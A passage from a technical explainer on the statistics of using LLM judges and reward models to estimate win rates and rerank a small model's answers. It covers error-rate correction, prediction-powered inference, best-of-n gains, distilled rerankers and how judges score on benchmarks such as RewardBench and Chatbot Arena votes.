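That range is still too narrow because it treats the 70% as exact. If the figure came from 100 comparisons that people had also judged, the judge's real accuracy could be between 61% and 79%, and the estimate of h would fall from 86% to 64% as accuracy rose across that range. An accuracy near 70% is realistic for open-ended chat. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2's choices matched 68.34% of human preferences in a dataset of chatbot comparisons.

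Correcting for symmetric errors can change the size of A's lead but not which model is ahead. The correction can also reverse the order when the errors favour one model.

### When the errors favour one system

Suppose A writes longer answers and the judge likes length. When people prefer A, the judge agrees 80% of the time, but when people prefer B, it agrees only 60% of the time. Call these rates q₁ and q₀. The general correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests, is

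h = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

For the same 58% win rate, it gives (0.58 + 0.60 − 1) / 0.40 = 0.45, so people prefer B. Overall, the judge agrees with people 69% of the time, almost the same as in the symmetric case. A researcher who knew only the win rate and the agreement rate could not tell which model was better.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) show in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if a judge agrees with people at a rate r, its win rate can differ from the human win rate by as much as 1 − r in either direction. With 70% agreement, a judged win rate of 58% is compatible with a human win rate anywhere from 28% to 88%. They add that leading models often differ by only a few percentage points, so without further assumptions a judge would need over 99% agreement on every model to guarantee the right ranking.

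The remedy is to measure q₁ and q₀ separately on a set of comparisons that people have labelled. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested this on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two anonymous chatbots. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, the raw win rates of all six models were biased. The researchers used a random 10% of the votes to estimate the two rates and corrected the win rates on the other 90%, which removed most of the bias. Over 100 random splits, their 95% intervals contained the true win rate 95% to 99% of the time, but the intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

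The two rates depend on which models the judge is comparing, so reusing them for other models would save money on labels but could be inaccurate. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.2 to judge Claude Opus 4 against several opponents. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the judge agreed with 82% of the votes for Claude and 64% of the votes for Gemini. Against Qwen3-235B, it agreed with 64% of the votes for Claude and 50% of the votes for Qwen, which is no better than chance. Each estimate came from fewer than 50 votes, so the figures are rough.

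Fiedler shows that correcting two models' scores with the same judge error rates can make the comparison less accurate. In this experiment, judges marked answers to multiple-choice biology questions as right or wrong, and Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B according to an answer key. The judge Mistral Large was far worse at marking Gemma's answers than Qwen's. Its q₀ + q₁ − 1, which is 0 for random marking and 1 for perfect marking, was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. Mistral's raw marks put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with one shared pair of error rates put Gemma 33.0 points behind, with an interval from 19.4 to 49.3 that excluded the true difference.

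Using separate error rates for each model avoided the false confidence, but the interval then ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. Mathematics was easier because the judge's accuracy did not clearly differ between the models, which were within 0.3 points of each other. The raw marks still put Gemma 4.6 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. A small judged lead is therefore weak evidence that one model is better, even when the judge appears equally accurate on both.

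A researcher could instead try to remove a known bias, for example by adjusting scores for length. This works only if people don't share the judge's preference. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) reports a test on Nectar, a dataset with seven ranked answers per prompt, where longer answers tended to rank higher. The method recovered 58% of the top two answers without the length adjustment and 52% with it.

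Error-rate correction also uses human labels inefficiently. Lee and colleagues compared it with asking people to vote on the same number of prompts and reporting the win rate from those votes. By their formula, when the two models are evenly matched and the judge's errors are symmetric, the judge must agree with people at least 85% of the time for the correction to be more precise, even with unlimited judged prompts. At 70% agreement, the correction needs about five times as many human labels for the same precision. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough, although GPT-4.1-mini was on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

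### Combining human labels with the judge's scores

A better method starts from the human votes and uses the judge to make them more precise. It is called prediction-powered inference, and Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced it in 2023. Suppose the judge compares A and B on 2,000 prompts and picks A on 58% of them. On another 200 prompts, drawn at random from the same source, both people and the judge compare the answers. People pick A on 51% of these and the judge picks A on 57%, so the judge has overstated A's win rate by 6 points. Subtracting that from the large sample gives

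58% + (51% − 57%) = 52%

This method needs no assumption about the judge's errors. If they favour A, the labelled sample will reflect that, apart from sampling error. But the 6-point correction is uncertain. If people and the judge disagree on 30% of prompts, the 95% interval is 7.8 points either way. The 200 human votes alone give 6.9 points, so using the judge in this form makes the estimate less precise.

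The improved version, known as PPI++, gives the judge a weight λ:

h = 51% + λ (58% − 57%)

A weight of 1 gives the original method, and a weight of 0 ignores the judge. The weight that minimizes the variance depends on how closely the judge's choices match people's, and here it is about 0.37. The estimate becomes 51.4%, plus or minus 6.4 points, or about 45% to 58%, so either model could be better. The judge's own win rate on 2,000 prompts had suggested a clear win for A, with an interval from 56% to 60%.

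Chen and colleagues compared the methods on three pairs of models from Chatbot Arena, using 10% of the votes as labels and computing 90% intervals. In some cases, the judge's uncorrected interval missed the true win rate in all 1,000 random splits. The error-rate correction's intervals always contained it, but they were 76 to 96 points wide, almost the full range of possible answers. PPI++ intervals were 27 to 30 points wide and contained the true rate about as often as they should. The judges still seem to have added little to the votes, because the 41 to 49 human votes alone would give intervals of about 23 to 26 points by the usual formula.

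PPI++ also did better in Fiedler's biology test. It correctly put Gemma ahead but overestimated the lead at 14.9 points, with an interval from 5.9 to 23.7.

Lee and colleagues still prefer the error-rate correction, because prediction-powered inference becomes biased when the labelled prompts differ from the rest, for example if people prefer A more often on the labelled ones. Their correction accounts for that difference, provided the judge's error rates are the same on both sets of prompts. A researcher comparing two models can easily avoid the problem by drawing the labelled prompts at random from the test set. The people labelling them should see the answers in random order, without knowing which model wrote them.

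The choice of which prompts to label, and how many, should not depend on results already seen. Labelling only the prompts where the scores are close, or stopping once A is ahead, violates the method's assumptions. According to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), most work of this kind assumes a sampling plan that does not depend on earlier preferences. The paper develops a method for rankings in which earlier votes affect which models people compare next.

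### How much labelling the judge saves

Dorner and colleagues proved a limit on the savings. Let ρ be the correlation between the judge's choices and people's, with each choice coded as 1 for A and 0 for B. However many prompts the judge scores, it can make each human label worth at most

1 / (1 − ρ²)

labels. They also proved that no other unbiased method can do better with the same kind of data. For two evenly matched models and symmetric errors, ρ is twice the agreement rate minus 1, which gives these limits:

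| Judge's agreement with people | Correlation ρ | 100 human labels are worth at most |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.4 | 119 |
| 80% | 0.6 | 156 |
| 85% | 0.7 | 196 |
| 90% | 0.8 | 278 |
| 95% | 0.9 | 526 |

The judge saves few human labels unless it is very accurate. When one model wins on most prompts, even high agreement between the judge and people can be useless. If people prefer model A on 90% of prompts and the judge picks A on a random 90%, they agree 82% of the time, but the correlation is zero, so the judge saves no labels. This could matter for the Stanford projects whose models beat an untrained one on over 90% of prompts.

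Dorner and colleagues show that the savings can never exceed a factor of two when the judge's agreement rate is no higher than the evaluated model's own score. A judge with 70 billion parameters and a model with half a billion are usually far from that case, so larger savings are possible in principle. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, the limit on savings rose above two when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. But on MT-Bench, where experts compared chatbots' answers, it stayed below two for all six models that GPT-4 judged.

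One advantage of a reward model here is that it gives the size of the gap as well as the winner. Dorner and colleagues found that replacing a judge's yes-or-no verdicts with its probabilities consistently increased the savings on MMLU. With Nemotron-70B-Reward, a researcher could use σ(Δ / T) for each prompt instead of a 1 or a 0. A narrow win would then count for less than a clear one, and the human labels would still correct any bias.

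The labels apply only to the two models that people compared, so each new version of a small model needs new labels. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Anchored Inference for Ranking New Models with Large Language Model Judges*, try to avoid this by learning from older models how strongly each judge responds to differences that people care about, and how features such as length bias it. They then place a new model on the human scale using only the judges' comparisons. On Chatbot Arena, this gave more accurate scores than the competing methods they tested. The method assumes that each judge treats the new model's answers as it treated the old ones, but Fiedler's biology results show that this assumption can fail. Even when it holds, the old human votes limit the precision, however many comparisons the judges make.

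## Reranking a small model's answers

A win rate combines hundreds of the reward model's judgments, but in reranking each judgment determines which answer a user reads. The reward model has to distinguish between several answers that one small model wrote to the same prompt, which is usually harder than telling a good model from a bad one.

### What best-of-n can gain

If the n candidates for a prompt are independent samples and their scores follow a normal distribution, the expected top score depends on n and the standard deviation of the scores.

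| Candidates (n) | Expected top score, in standard deviations above the mean | Upper bound on KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.64 |
| 8 | 1.42 | 1.20 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.84 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 3.17 |

Going from one candidate answer to four raises the top score by 1.03 standard deviations. Going from four to 16 adds 0.74, and from 16 to 64 adds 0.58. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) describes this as a trade-off between reward and compute, with diminishing returns from each additional answer.

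In one of the Stanford projects, best-of-3 raised the untrained model's average score by 5.6 points and the DPO-trained model's by only 3.1, because the untrained model's scores varied more. The expected best of three scores is 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, so by the same arithmetic, the standard deviation must have been about 6.6 for the untrained model and 3.7 for the trained one.

Those gains are in the judge's scores. To find the gain in true quality, let r be the within-prompt correlation between score and quality, let q be the standard deviation of quality among answers to the prompt, and let eₙ be the number in the table's second column. If quality rises with the score in a straight line, then

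expected true gain = r × eₙ × q

Suppose human ratings of a small model's answers have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and the reward model's scores have a correlation of r = 0.4 with those ratings. Best-of-4 then gains 0.4 × 1.03 × 1.5 = 0.62 points, compared with 1.54 for a perfect judge. Sampling 16 candidates raises the gain to 1.06 points, while a better judge with r = 0.7 would gain 1.08 with only four. These estimates assume that human ratings rise linearly with reward scores, which is least safe at the very highest scores, where true quality can level off or fall.

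Generating more candidates may help little when the judge is weak. In *Mid-Harness* (2026), a 9-billion-parameter model working at a computer terminal proposes several next actions, and a verifier picks one. When the small model itself chose from the full list, going from 4 to 8 candidates raised the success rate only from 49.3% to 51.0%. GPT-5.6 Sol did substantially better as the verifier, using the same method.

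The table's last column is the KL divergence, which measures how far selection shifts the answers from the small model's normal output. It is calculated by dividing the probability that best-of-n returns an answer by the probability that the small model writes it in one try, taking the logarithm, and averaging over the answers that best-of-n returns.

To calculate it, replace each score with u, the share of the small model's answers that score lower. For a single answer, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of n, its density is n uⁿ⁻¹, because any of the n candidates can come first and the other n − 1 must all score lower. The average of log u under this density is −1/n, so

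KL = log n + (n − 1) × (−1/n) = log n − (n − 1)/n

This is exact if every answer is different and no scores tie, and an upper bound otherwise. For example, if a model always writes the same answer, the KL divergence is zero regardless of the number of samples.

The KL divergences are small because best-of-n can make an answer at most n times as likely as before, so it can't return anything the small model would never write. Training can move a model much further, and KL divergence lets researchers compare the two methods on one scale.

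### Correlation within a prompt

The gain depends on r among answers to the same prompt, but researchers often report a correlation pooled over all prompts and answers. Landesberg shows that the pooled figure can be misleading. The main test used 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena with four candidate answers each. Llama 3.3 70B wrote three of them, one under a different system prompt, and a 405-billion-parameter Llama model wrote the fourth. GPT-5 scored every answer from 0 to 100, and the dataset's own quality score served as the gold reward.

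Landesberg reports two measures of success. Top-1 accuracy is how often the judge picks the best candidate. Recovery is the share of the possible gain that the judge captures:

recovery = (quality of judge's pick − average quality) / (quality of best candidate − average quality)

In the example about the blue sky, recovery was 50%.

| Measure | GPT-5's result |
|---|---|
| Correlation over all answers | 0.47 |
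| Within-prompt correlation | 0.27 |
| Pairs of candidates with equal scores | 67% |
| Correct order when neither the judge nor the gold reward ties | 67.6% |
| Top-1 accuracy (random choice gives 25%) | 31.6% |
| Recovery | 21.0% |

The two correlations differ because 81% of the variance in the gold scores was between prompts. Suppose four answers to an easy question each deserve about 90 and four answers to an obscure legal question each deserve about 30. A judge that gives the first four 90 and the other four 30 will have a very high overall correlation, but it can only choose among the answers to either question at random.

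Under the normal model, recovery should equal r, because the judge's expected gain is r times a perfect judge's. Landesberg's comparison of five judges on 500 of the prompts fits this well:

| Judge | Overall correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
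| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

Landesberg suggests that best-of-4 becomes worthwhile at a within-prompt correlation of about 0.4. The paper also estimates that a correlation of 0.17 is enough for 25% recovery, but that looks too optimistic, since GPT-5 had a correlation of 0.27 and recovered only 21%.

These figures depend as much on the candidates as on the judge. When Landesberg added a deliberately unhelpful fifth answer to each prompt, GPT-5's overall correlation rose to 0.82 and its recovery to 67.2%, although it was no better at separating the four good answers. A judge for a small model therefore needs testing on several answers from that model.

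Landesberg ran one test of this kind, with 24 prompts and four samples per prompt from Llama 3.3 70B. GPT-4.1-mini was the judge, and GPT-5.2's scores were the gold reward. The within-prompt correlation was 0.29, but recovery was only 2.2%. With so few prompts, the result is too uncertain to show whether the rule fails for samples from a single model.

### Ties and weak signals

GPT-5's coarse scale made selection worse. In a sample of 500 prompts, at least two candidates tied for first place for 99% of prompts, and the program chose among them at random.

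On Landesberg's 7,000 pairs, recovery rose from 21.1% to 61.2% when GPT-5 compared the two answers directly instead of scoring them separately. Where the separate scores had tied but the gold reward was higher for one answer, GPT-5 usually picked one in the direct comparison, and 78.5% of those picks were right. Part of the 61.2% comes from 500 easy pairs that included the unhelpful answer.

Comparing candidates in pairs lost its advantage over scoring them separately when there were four candidates. On 100 prompts, GPT-4.1-mini recovered 26.2% of the possible gain by scoring candidates separately and 12.3% by comparing all six pairs, which took 2.4 times as many tokens. On 40 prompts, GPT-5 recovered 79.8% with scores and 68.6% with comparisons. These samples are small, but they give no reason to expect a benefit from comparing every pair.

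Nemotron-70B-Reward's scores move in steps of 0.125 and have a standard deviation of 3.7, so two candidates would tie only about 1% of the time. But a fine scale doesn't ensure that the judge ranks the better answer first. When Landesberg had the judge score each answer five times and averaged the results, ties for first place fell from 99% of prompts to 29%, while accuracy rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%.

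Recalibrating the scores can't help either if it keeps them in the same order. Across the five judges, it raised the overall correlation by about 23% on average and left recovery almost unchanged. Dividing every gap by a constant T, as in the earlier formula for preference probabilities, makes the probabilities more accurate but likewise never changes which candidate wins.

A researcher can estimate r directly by having people rate four of the small model's answers to each of 100 prompts. For an r near 0.4, the standard error is about 0.05, which is accurate enough to tell a useful judge from a nearly useless one before the researcher pays to rerank thousands of answers.

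### Reranking against simpler methods

Random choice is an easy baseline to beat. A user who wants one good answer would normally use greedy decoding, in which the model always writes the most probable next token. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators*, compared reranking with this baseline in a benchmark called JETTS. Their generators had 6.7 to 72 billion parameters. For each prompt, a generator wrote one greedy answer and nine sampled at a temperature of 1.0, and a judge chose among the ten. They measured the benefit as

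helpfulness = (judge's result − greedy result) / (perfect selector's result − greedy result)

A score of 0 means the judge did no better than the greedy answer, and 1 means it always picked the best candidate. Random choice averaged −0.193 because the sampled answers were usually worse than the greedy one, so a reranker has to make up that loss to reach 0. The two best prompted judges, both with 70 billion parameters, averaged 0.177 and 0.171, and the leaderboard's best reward model averaged 0.113. Several small judges scored below 0.

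The next table gives results for some of the smallest generators. The reward model is Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B because the benchmark did not include Nemotron-70B-Reward. GSM8K and MATH contain mathematics problems, and HumanEval+ and MBPP+ contain programming tasks. The AlpacaEval figure is how often GPT-4 Turbo prefers the generator's answer to its own.

| Generator and test | Random | Greedy | Reward model | Majority vote | Perfect selector |
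|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 82.1 | 85.7 | 90.4 | 90.8 | 96.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH | 22.0 | 24.7 | 29.8 | 33.1 | 53.5 |
| DeepSeek Math 7B, GSM8K | 79.8 | 81.0 | 87.8 | 87.5 | 95.5 |
| DeepSeek Math 7B, MATH | 17.0 | 18.7 | 24.4 | 25.7 | 47.2 |
| DeepSeek Coder 6.7B, HumanEval+ | 67.6 | 72.0 | 77.4 | – | 86.6 |
| DeepSeek Coder 6.7B, MBPP+ | 62.1 | 66.1 | 58.2 | – | 79.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B, HumanEval+ | 81.5 | 86.6 | 82.3 | – | 93.9 |
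| Llama 3.1 8B, AlpacaEval | 26.8 | 27.3 | 39.0 | – | 55.1 |

On mathematics, the reward model beat greedy decoding by 5 to 7 points, but majority vote did about as well or better. Majority vote returns the most common final answer among the candidates, so it needs no judge. Zhou and colleagues found that no judge reliably beat it, except for 70B judges with weaker generators. On Llama 3.1 8B's GSM8K answers, for example, SFR-Judge 70B reached 93.7%, compared with 90.8% for majority vote. The judge compared all 45 pairs of candidates in both orders, which took 90 judgments per problem.

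Programming results were inconsistent. The reward model helped DeepSeek Coder on one test and did worse than choosing at random on the other. For Qwen's coding model on HumanEval+, all three reward models in the benchmark picked worse answers than greedy decoding produced.

The clearest gain was on AlpacaEval, the benchmark closest to the chat requests that Nemotron-70B-Reward was trained on. For Llama 3.1 8B, the reward model closed 42% of the gap between the greedy result and a perfect selector's. Most of that gain remained after correcting for GPT-4 Turbo's preference for longer answers, with the score rising from 25.3% to 35.6%. Small generators had no special advantage here, since the reward model closed 36% to 43% of the gap for the three larger ones.

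On mathematics, the judge's helpfulness rose with the ratio of its parameter count to the generator's. The ratio had little effect on instruction following and none on programming. The largest ratio in the benchmark was about 10, so it is unknown whether the trend on mathematics continues to 140, the ratio between a 70B judge and the half-billion-parameter model in the Stanford projects.

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested a smaller generator, Llama 3.2 3B, in *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling*. A single sampled answer was correct on 53.0% of GSM8K problems. Reranking with Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B raised accuracy to 77.2% with four candidates, 81.8% with 16 and 85.2% with 64. The 8B Llama started at 80.4% and reached about 89% with each number of candidates. On MATH, the 3B model's accuracy rose from 39.0% to 43.8% with four candidates,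 48.4% with 16 and 48.8% with 64. These gains look larger than those in JETTS partly because the baseline is an answer sampled at a temperature of 1.0, and a greedy answer would probably have been better.

### Training a small reranker on the judge's scores

A 70B judge accounts for nearly all the computation in reranking, so it takes less compute to use the judge once to label training data, then select answers with a small reranker trained on those labels.

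The small model first writes, say, four answers to each of 10,000 prompts, and the judge scores them all. That is 40,000 calls, well within the free allowance in the Stanford handout. Four scores give six pairs per prompt, and the reranker learns to put each pair in the judge's order. Let Δ be the judge's score gap for a pair and D the reranker's. The training target and loss are

t = σ(Δ / T)

L = −t log σ(D) − (1 − t) log(1 − σ(D))

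If t is 1 for every pair, this is the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. If t reflects the size of the gap, the reranker can also learn which of the judge's preferences are strong. In the blue-sky example, B scored 7 points above C and 1.5 above D. With T = 1, the targets are 0.999 and 0.82, so training pushes B far above C but only moderately above D. A reranker can also learn to predict the scores themselves if the researcher first subtracts each prompt's average, because scores aren't comparable across prompts.

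Jiang, Lin and Ren (2022) worked out much of the practical method in *PairReranker*, before large judges were common. Their reranker takes the source text and two candidates together as input. They trained it on automatic measures of text quality such as BLEU, which counts the words and phrases that an answer shares with a reference. Training on one pair per source, the best candidate and the worst, was enough for decent results. They shuffled the order within each pair so that the reranker would not favor a position. To choose among m candidates, the program compares two and then compares the winner with the next candidate, repeating this for a total of m − 1 comparisons.

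Jiang and colleagues also found that a reranker performs badly if its training candidates are better than those it will rank in use. This happens when the candidates come from a generator that was trained on the same examples. They avoided this by training two generators, each on half the data, and using each to generate candidates for the other half. For a small chat model, the equivalent is to collect candidates on prompts the model wasn't trained on, and again after any further training that changes its outputs.

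Copying a judge can work well when answers are either right or wrong. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) describes Weaver, a system that combines the verdicts of 33 reward models and prompted language models, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, into one score. Weaver estimates each judge's reliability mainly from how often it agrees with the others, but also uses the correct answers to about 1% of the test questions. It averaged 87.7% on reasoning and mathematics when Llama 3.3 70B wrote the answers.

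The team trained a 400-million-parameter reranker on Weaver's scores. It kept 98.7% of Weaver's accuracy and cut the compute for judging by up to 99.97%. The paper describes the 98.7% as a share of the accuracy in one place and as a share of the gain from reranking in another. If it is a share of the accuracy, which was 87.7%, the small reranker lost about 1.1 points. Weaver's gain over a single answer was about 14.5 points, so the small reranker would have kept about 92% of it.

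*Mid-Harness* used a similar method on its terminal agent. The team collected 117,000 comparisons from GPT-5.6 Sol and trained the 9B model to reproduce its reasoning, scores and verdicts. This verifier raised the agent's success rate without changing the model that proposed the actions.

There is less evidence for open-ended chat, and *Tiny Reward Models* suggests that it is harder for small rerankers. The paper describes models with 150 and 400 million parameters, trained on public preference data without imitating a judge model, with a separate specialist for each subject. On RewardBench, the 400M specialists scored 91.2% on reasoning, slightly above an older 70B reward model, but only 78.8% on chat, where the 70B model scored 89.7%. The 150M chat specialist scored 73.5%, while a single 400M model trained on all subjects scored 71.0% on chat. The comparison with the 70B model favors the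 small models, because they were given both answers at once while the 70B model scored each answer separately.

### Reading the generator's hidden states

A reranker can be even smaller if it uses the generator's hidden states, the vectors that the generator computes at every layer for each token. These vectors carry information about whether the answer is right. Guo and colleagues found that a simple linear classifier could use the hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B to tell correct from incorrect MATH solutions with about 80% accuracy.

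Their reranker, SWIFT, joins the vectors from all layers at each token and applies one linear layer to produce a reward rₜ and a weight gₜ between 0 and 1. The answer's score is the weighted average:

R = Σ gₜ rₜ / Σ gₜ

The weights let some tokens count more than others. For Llama 3.2 3B, SWIFT has about 180,000 parameters, less than 0.01% of the generator's size. It uses vectors the generator has already computed, so it doesn't need to process the answer again.

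| Llama 3.2 3B, correct answers (%) | Best of 4 | Best of 16 | Best of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, Skywork-Reward 8B | 43.8 | 48.4 | 48.8 |
| MATH, SWIFT | 49.8 | 54.6 | 53.6 |
| GSM8K, Skywork-Reward 8B | 77.2 | 81.8 | 85.2 |
| GSM8K, SWIFT | 80.0 | 86.4 | 87.6 |

SWIFT had a training advantage over the Skywork model, which is a general-purpose judge. For each dataset, SWIFT learned from eight solutions to each of 6,000 problems, with each solution labeled correct or incorrect. Guo and colleagues also fine-tuned a 7B reward model on the same kind of data. It came close to SWIFT on GSM8K, averaging 88.4% against 89.0% across three generators, but trailed on MATH with 51.1% against 57.5%.

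For chat, where there are no correct answers, a researcher could replace the correctness labels with Nemotron-70B-Reward's scores, though Guo and colleagues did not test this. This type of reranker works only with the generator whose vectors it was trained on, because other models' vectors encode information differently.

### How copying errors add to the judge's errors

A reranker that copies a judge has two sources of error. The judge can be wrong about quality, and the reranker can be wrong about the judge. If Q is an answer's true quality, J the judge's score and G the copy's score, all on the same scale, then

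G − Q = (J − Q) + (G − J)

If the two errors are unrelated, their variances add. Suppose the judge agrees with people on 70% of pairs and the copy agrees with the judge on 90%. The copy agrees with people when both are right or when its mistake reverses the judge's:

0.70 × 0.90 + 0.30 × 0.10 = 0.66

If the copy's departures from the judge are unrelated to quality, the within-prompt correlations again multiply. With a correlation of 0.4 between judge and quality and 0.8 between copy and judge, the copy's correlation with quality is 0.32. Best-of-4 selection with the copy then improves true quality by 0.33 standard deviations, compared with 0.41 with the judge.

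More candidates can make up for this loss. Best-of-7 with the copy gains about 0.43 standard deviations. With a 100-token prompt and 300-token answers, generating seven answers with a half-billion-parameter model and scoring them with a 400M reranker takes about 5 trillion operations, compared with about 226 trillion for best-of-4 with the 70B judge.

However, the copy's errors may be related to quality. With correlations of 0.4 and 0.8, the copy's true correlation with quality could mathematically be anywhere from −0.23 to 0.87. The copy could be better than the judge if training on thousands of scores averages out some of the judge's random mistakes. It could be worse if it learns the judge's simpler preferences, such as for long answers, but misses harder ones, such as for factual accuracy. Even a copy with a high agreement rate with the judge therefore needs its own test against human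 ratings or correct answers.

A researcher can reduce the loss by using the copy to make a shortlist. The small model writes 16 answers, the copy keeps four, and the large judge chooses among them. The judge scores no more answers than in best-of-4, and a good answer only has to be in the copy's top four for the judge to score it.

The same approach is useful when a reliable check is slow, such as running a long set of tests on a program. *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (2026) treats the reward score as a noisy guide to which answers will pass, and bases its method on the probability that an answer with a given score is correct. If answers with high scores pass more often, testing them first will usually find a correct one sooner, and a ranking mistake leads to an extra test rather than a wrong answer for the user.

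## How often the judge agrees with people and with correct answers

Few researchers measure how well a judge ranks their own small model's answers. Most choose a judge by its accuracy on a public benchmark, which is the share of prompts where it gives the top score to the answer the benchmark's makers count as best. Accuracy varies a lot between benchmarks. For example, Nemotron-70B-Reward scores 94.1% on RewardBench and 66.9% on JudgeBench. Accuracy depends a lot on who decided which answer was best and how different the answers are.

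### RewardBench and its labels

RewardBench gives a judge two answers per prompt, so guessing scores 50%. Chat items pair a good answer with a bad one, and Chat-Hard items pair a great answer with a good one. Safety items compare refusing an unsafe request with complying, and Reasoning items compare correct and incorrect mathematics or code. On 1 October 2024, Nemotron-70B-Reward ranked first among more than 140 models, 0.3 points ahead of the smaller Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B.

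The Nemotron judge scored higher than Skywork's in every category except Chat-Hard, where it scored 85.7 against 91.4. To investigate, Wang and colleagues grouped the Chat-Hard items by who had chosen the better answer. Most of these items come from LLMBar, a test of whether a judge can tell which answer follows the instructions.

| Chat-Hard subset | Who chose the better answer | Nemotron-70B-Reward | Skywork 27B | Gap |
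|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar natural | People | 95.0 | 96.0 | 1.0 |
| LLMBar neighbor | People | 88.8 | 89.6 | 0.8 |
| LLMBar manual | People | 76.1 | 78.3 | 2.2 |
| LLMBar GPTInst | GPT-4 | 87.0 | 97.8 | 10.8 |
| LLMBar GPTOut | GPT-4 | 72.3 | 91.5 | 19.2 |
| MT-Bench hard | GPT-4 | 75.7 | 86.5 | 10.8 |

People labelled 280 of these items and GPT-4 labelled 176. The Nemotron judge agreed with 249 of the human labels and the Skywork judge with 252. For GPT-4's labels, the counts were 142 and 165, a difference too large to be chance. If RewardBench dropped the items that GPT-4 labelled, the Nemotron judge's overall lead over the Skywork judge would grow from 0.3 points to about 1.5.

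Wang and colleagues suggest that Skywork's judge learned GPT-4's preferences from a training dataset that included GPT-4's judgments. They had an interest in explaining away their own model's one weak category, and nobody retrained the Skywork judge without that dataset to check. The items GPT-4 labelled may also differ from the rest in other ways. Still, the pattern is hard to explain if both sets of labels measure the same thing. A judge can apparently score higher on a benchmark by matching another judge's preferences, which doesn't help a researcher who wants answers that people prefer.

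### Votes from the public

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduces Preference Proxy Evaluations, a benchmark that uses no machine labels. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual way of training a chat model with a reward model. The first of the benchmark's two parts consists of 16,038 votes that 6,120 people cast on Chatbot Arena between answers from 20 leading models. The researchers left out ties when computing accuracy, so random guessing scores 50% here too.

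The results were collected around the time NVIDIA released Nemotron-70B-Reward and do not include it. They do include an older and larger NVIDIA judge, Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, which learned to predict ratings instead of preferences.

| Judge | All votes | English prompts | Other languages | Rank correlation over the 20 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted to compare answers | 67.7% | 67.8% | 67.6% | 0.96 |
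| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 65.5% | 67.9% | 0.93 |
| Always choose the longer answer | 59.8% | 61.3% | 58.0% | 0.34 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 59.3% | 57.5% | 61.6% | 0.86 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6% | 55.2% | 58.4% | 0.95 |

Athene-RM-70B was the most accurate reward model. Several of the benchmark's creators had also helped build the Athene models, although they could not control how the public voted. NVIDIA's judge did slightly worse than a rule that always picks the longer answer. This comparison makes it look weaker than it was, because voters often chose the longer answer. When they chose the shorter one, NVIDIA's judge agreed with them 62.7% of the time, more often than any other judge in the study.

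The Skywork judge had nearly topped RewardBench but came last of the 29 entries here. This fits the suspicion that its RewardBench score partly reflected agreement with GPT-4. Yet it ranked the 20 chat models almost exactly as voters did. Each model appears in about 1,600 votes, so a judge's random mistakes mostly cancel out when it compares models, but not when it picks single answers. The length rule matched more individual votes than the Skywork judge but ranked the models badly.

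### How often people agree with one another

An accuracy of 67% looks poor beside 94.1%, but people disagree too. The raw agreement among NVIDIA's own annotators, a weighted kappa of 0.489, gives a rough idea of how much. This kind of kappa behaves much like a correlation. If two sets of preferences follow a normal distribution with correlation ρ, they favor the same answer with probability

1/2 + arcsin(ρ) / π

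For ρ = 0.489 this is 66%, so two annotators would choose different answers about a third of the time.

A perfect judge would agree with one person's vote more often than a second annotator would, because it would match the average preference of many people and only the single vote would contain noise. Its correlation with that vote would be √0.489 = 0.70, which gives a ceiling of 75% agreement, so the best judges' 67% or 68% is closer to the ceiling than it appears. The comparison is loose because Chatbot Arena's voters had no shared guidelines, which probably lowers the ceiling, while leaving out ties probably raises it.

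Human votes can also be biased. NVIDIA's annotators preferred the second answer in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. Wang and colleagues could not tell whether the order influenced the annotators or stronger models had written more of the second answers. They considered the effect small compared with the 25% to 75% order bias that other researchers had measured in prompted chat models.

RewardBench scores can go well above 75% because the answers in most of its items clearly differ. That makes the labels reliable, but it also makes the test easier than choosing among four similar answers from one small model.

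### Answers with a checkable result

The second part of Preference Proxy Evaluations is closer to reranking. Four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o mini, each wrote 32 answers per question, and a program could check whether each answer was correct. The researchers discarded most questions that a model almost always got right or wrong. They then gave the judges pairs of answers from the same model, one correct and one incorrect.

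| Judge | General knowledge | Mathematics | Graduate-level science | Code | Following instructions | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
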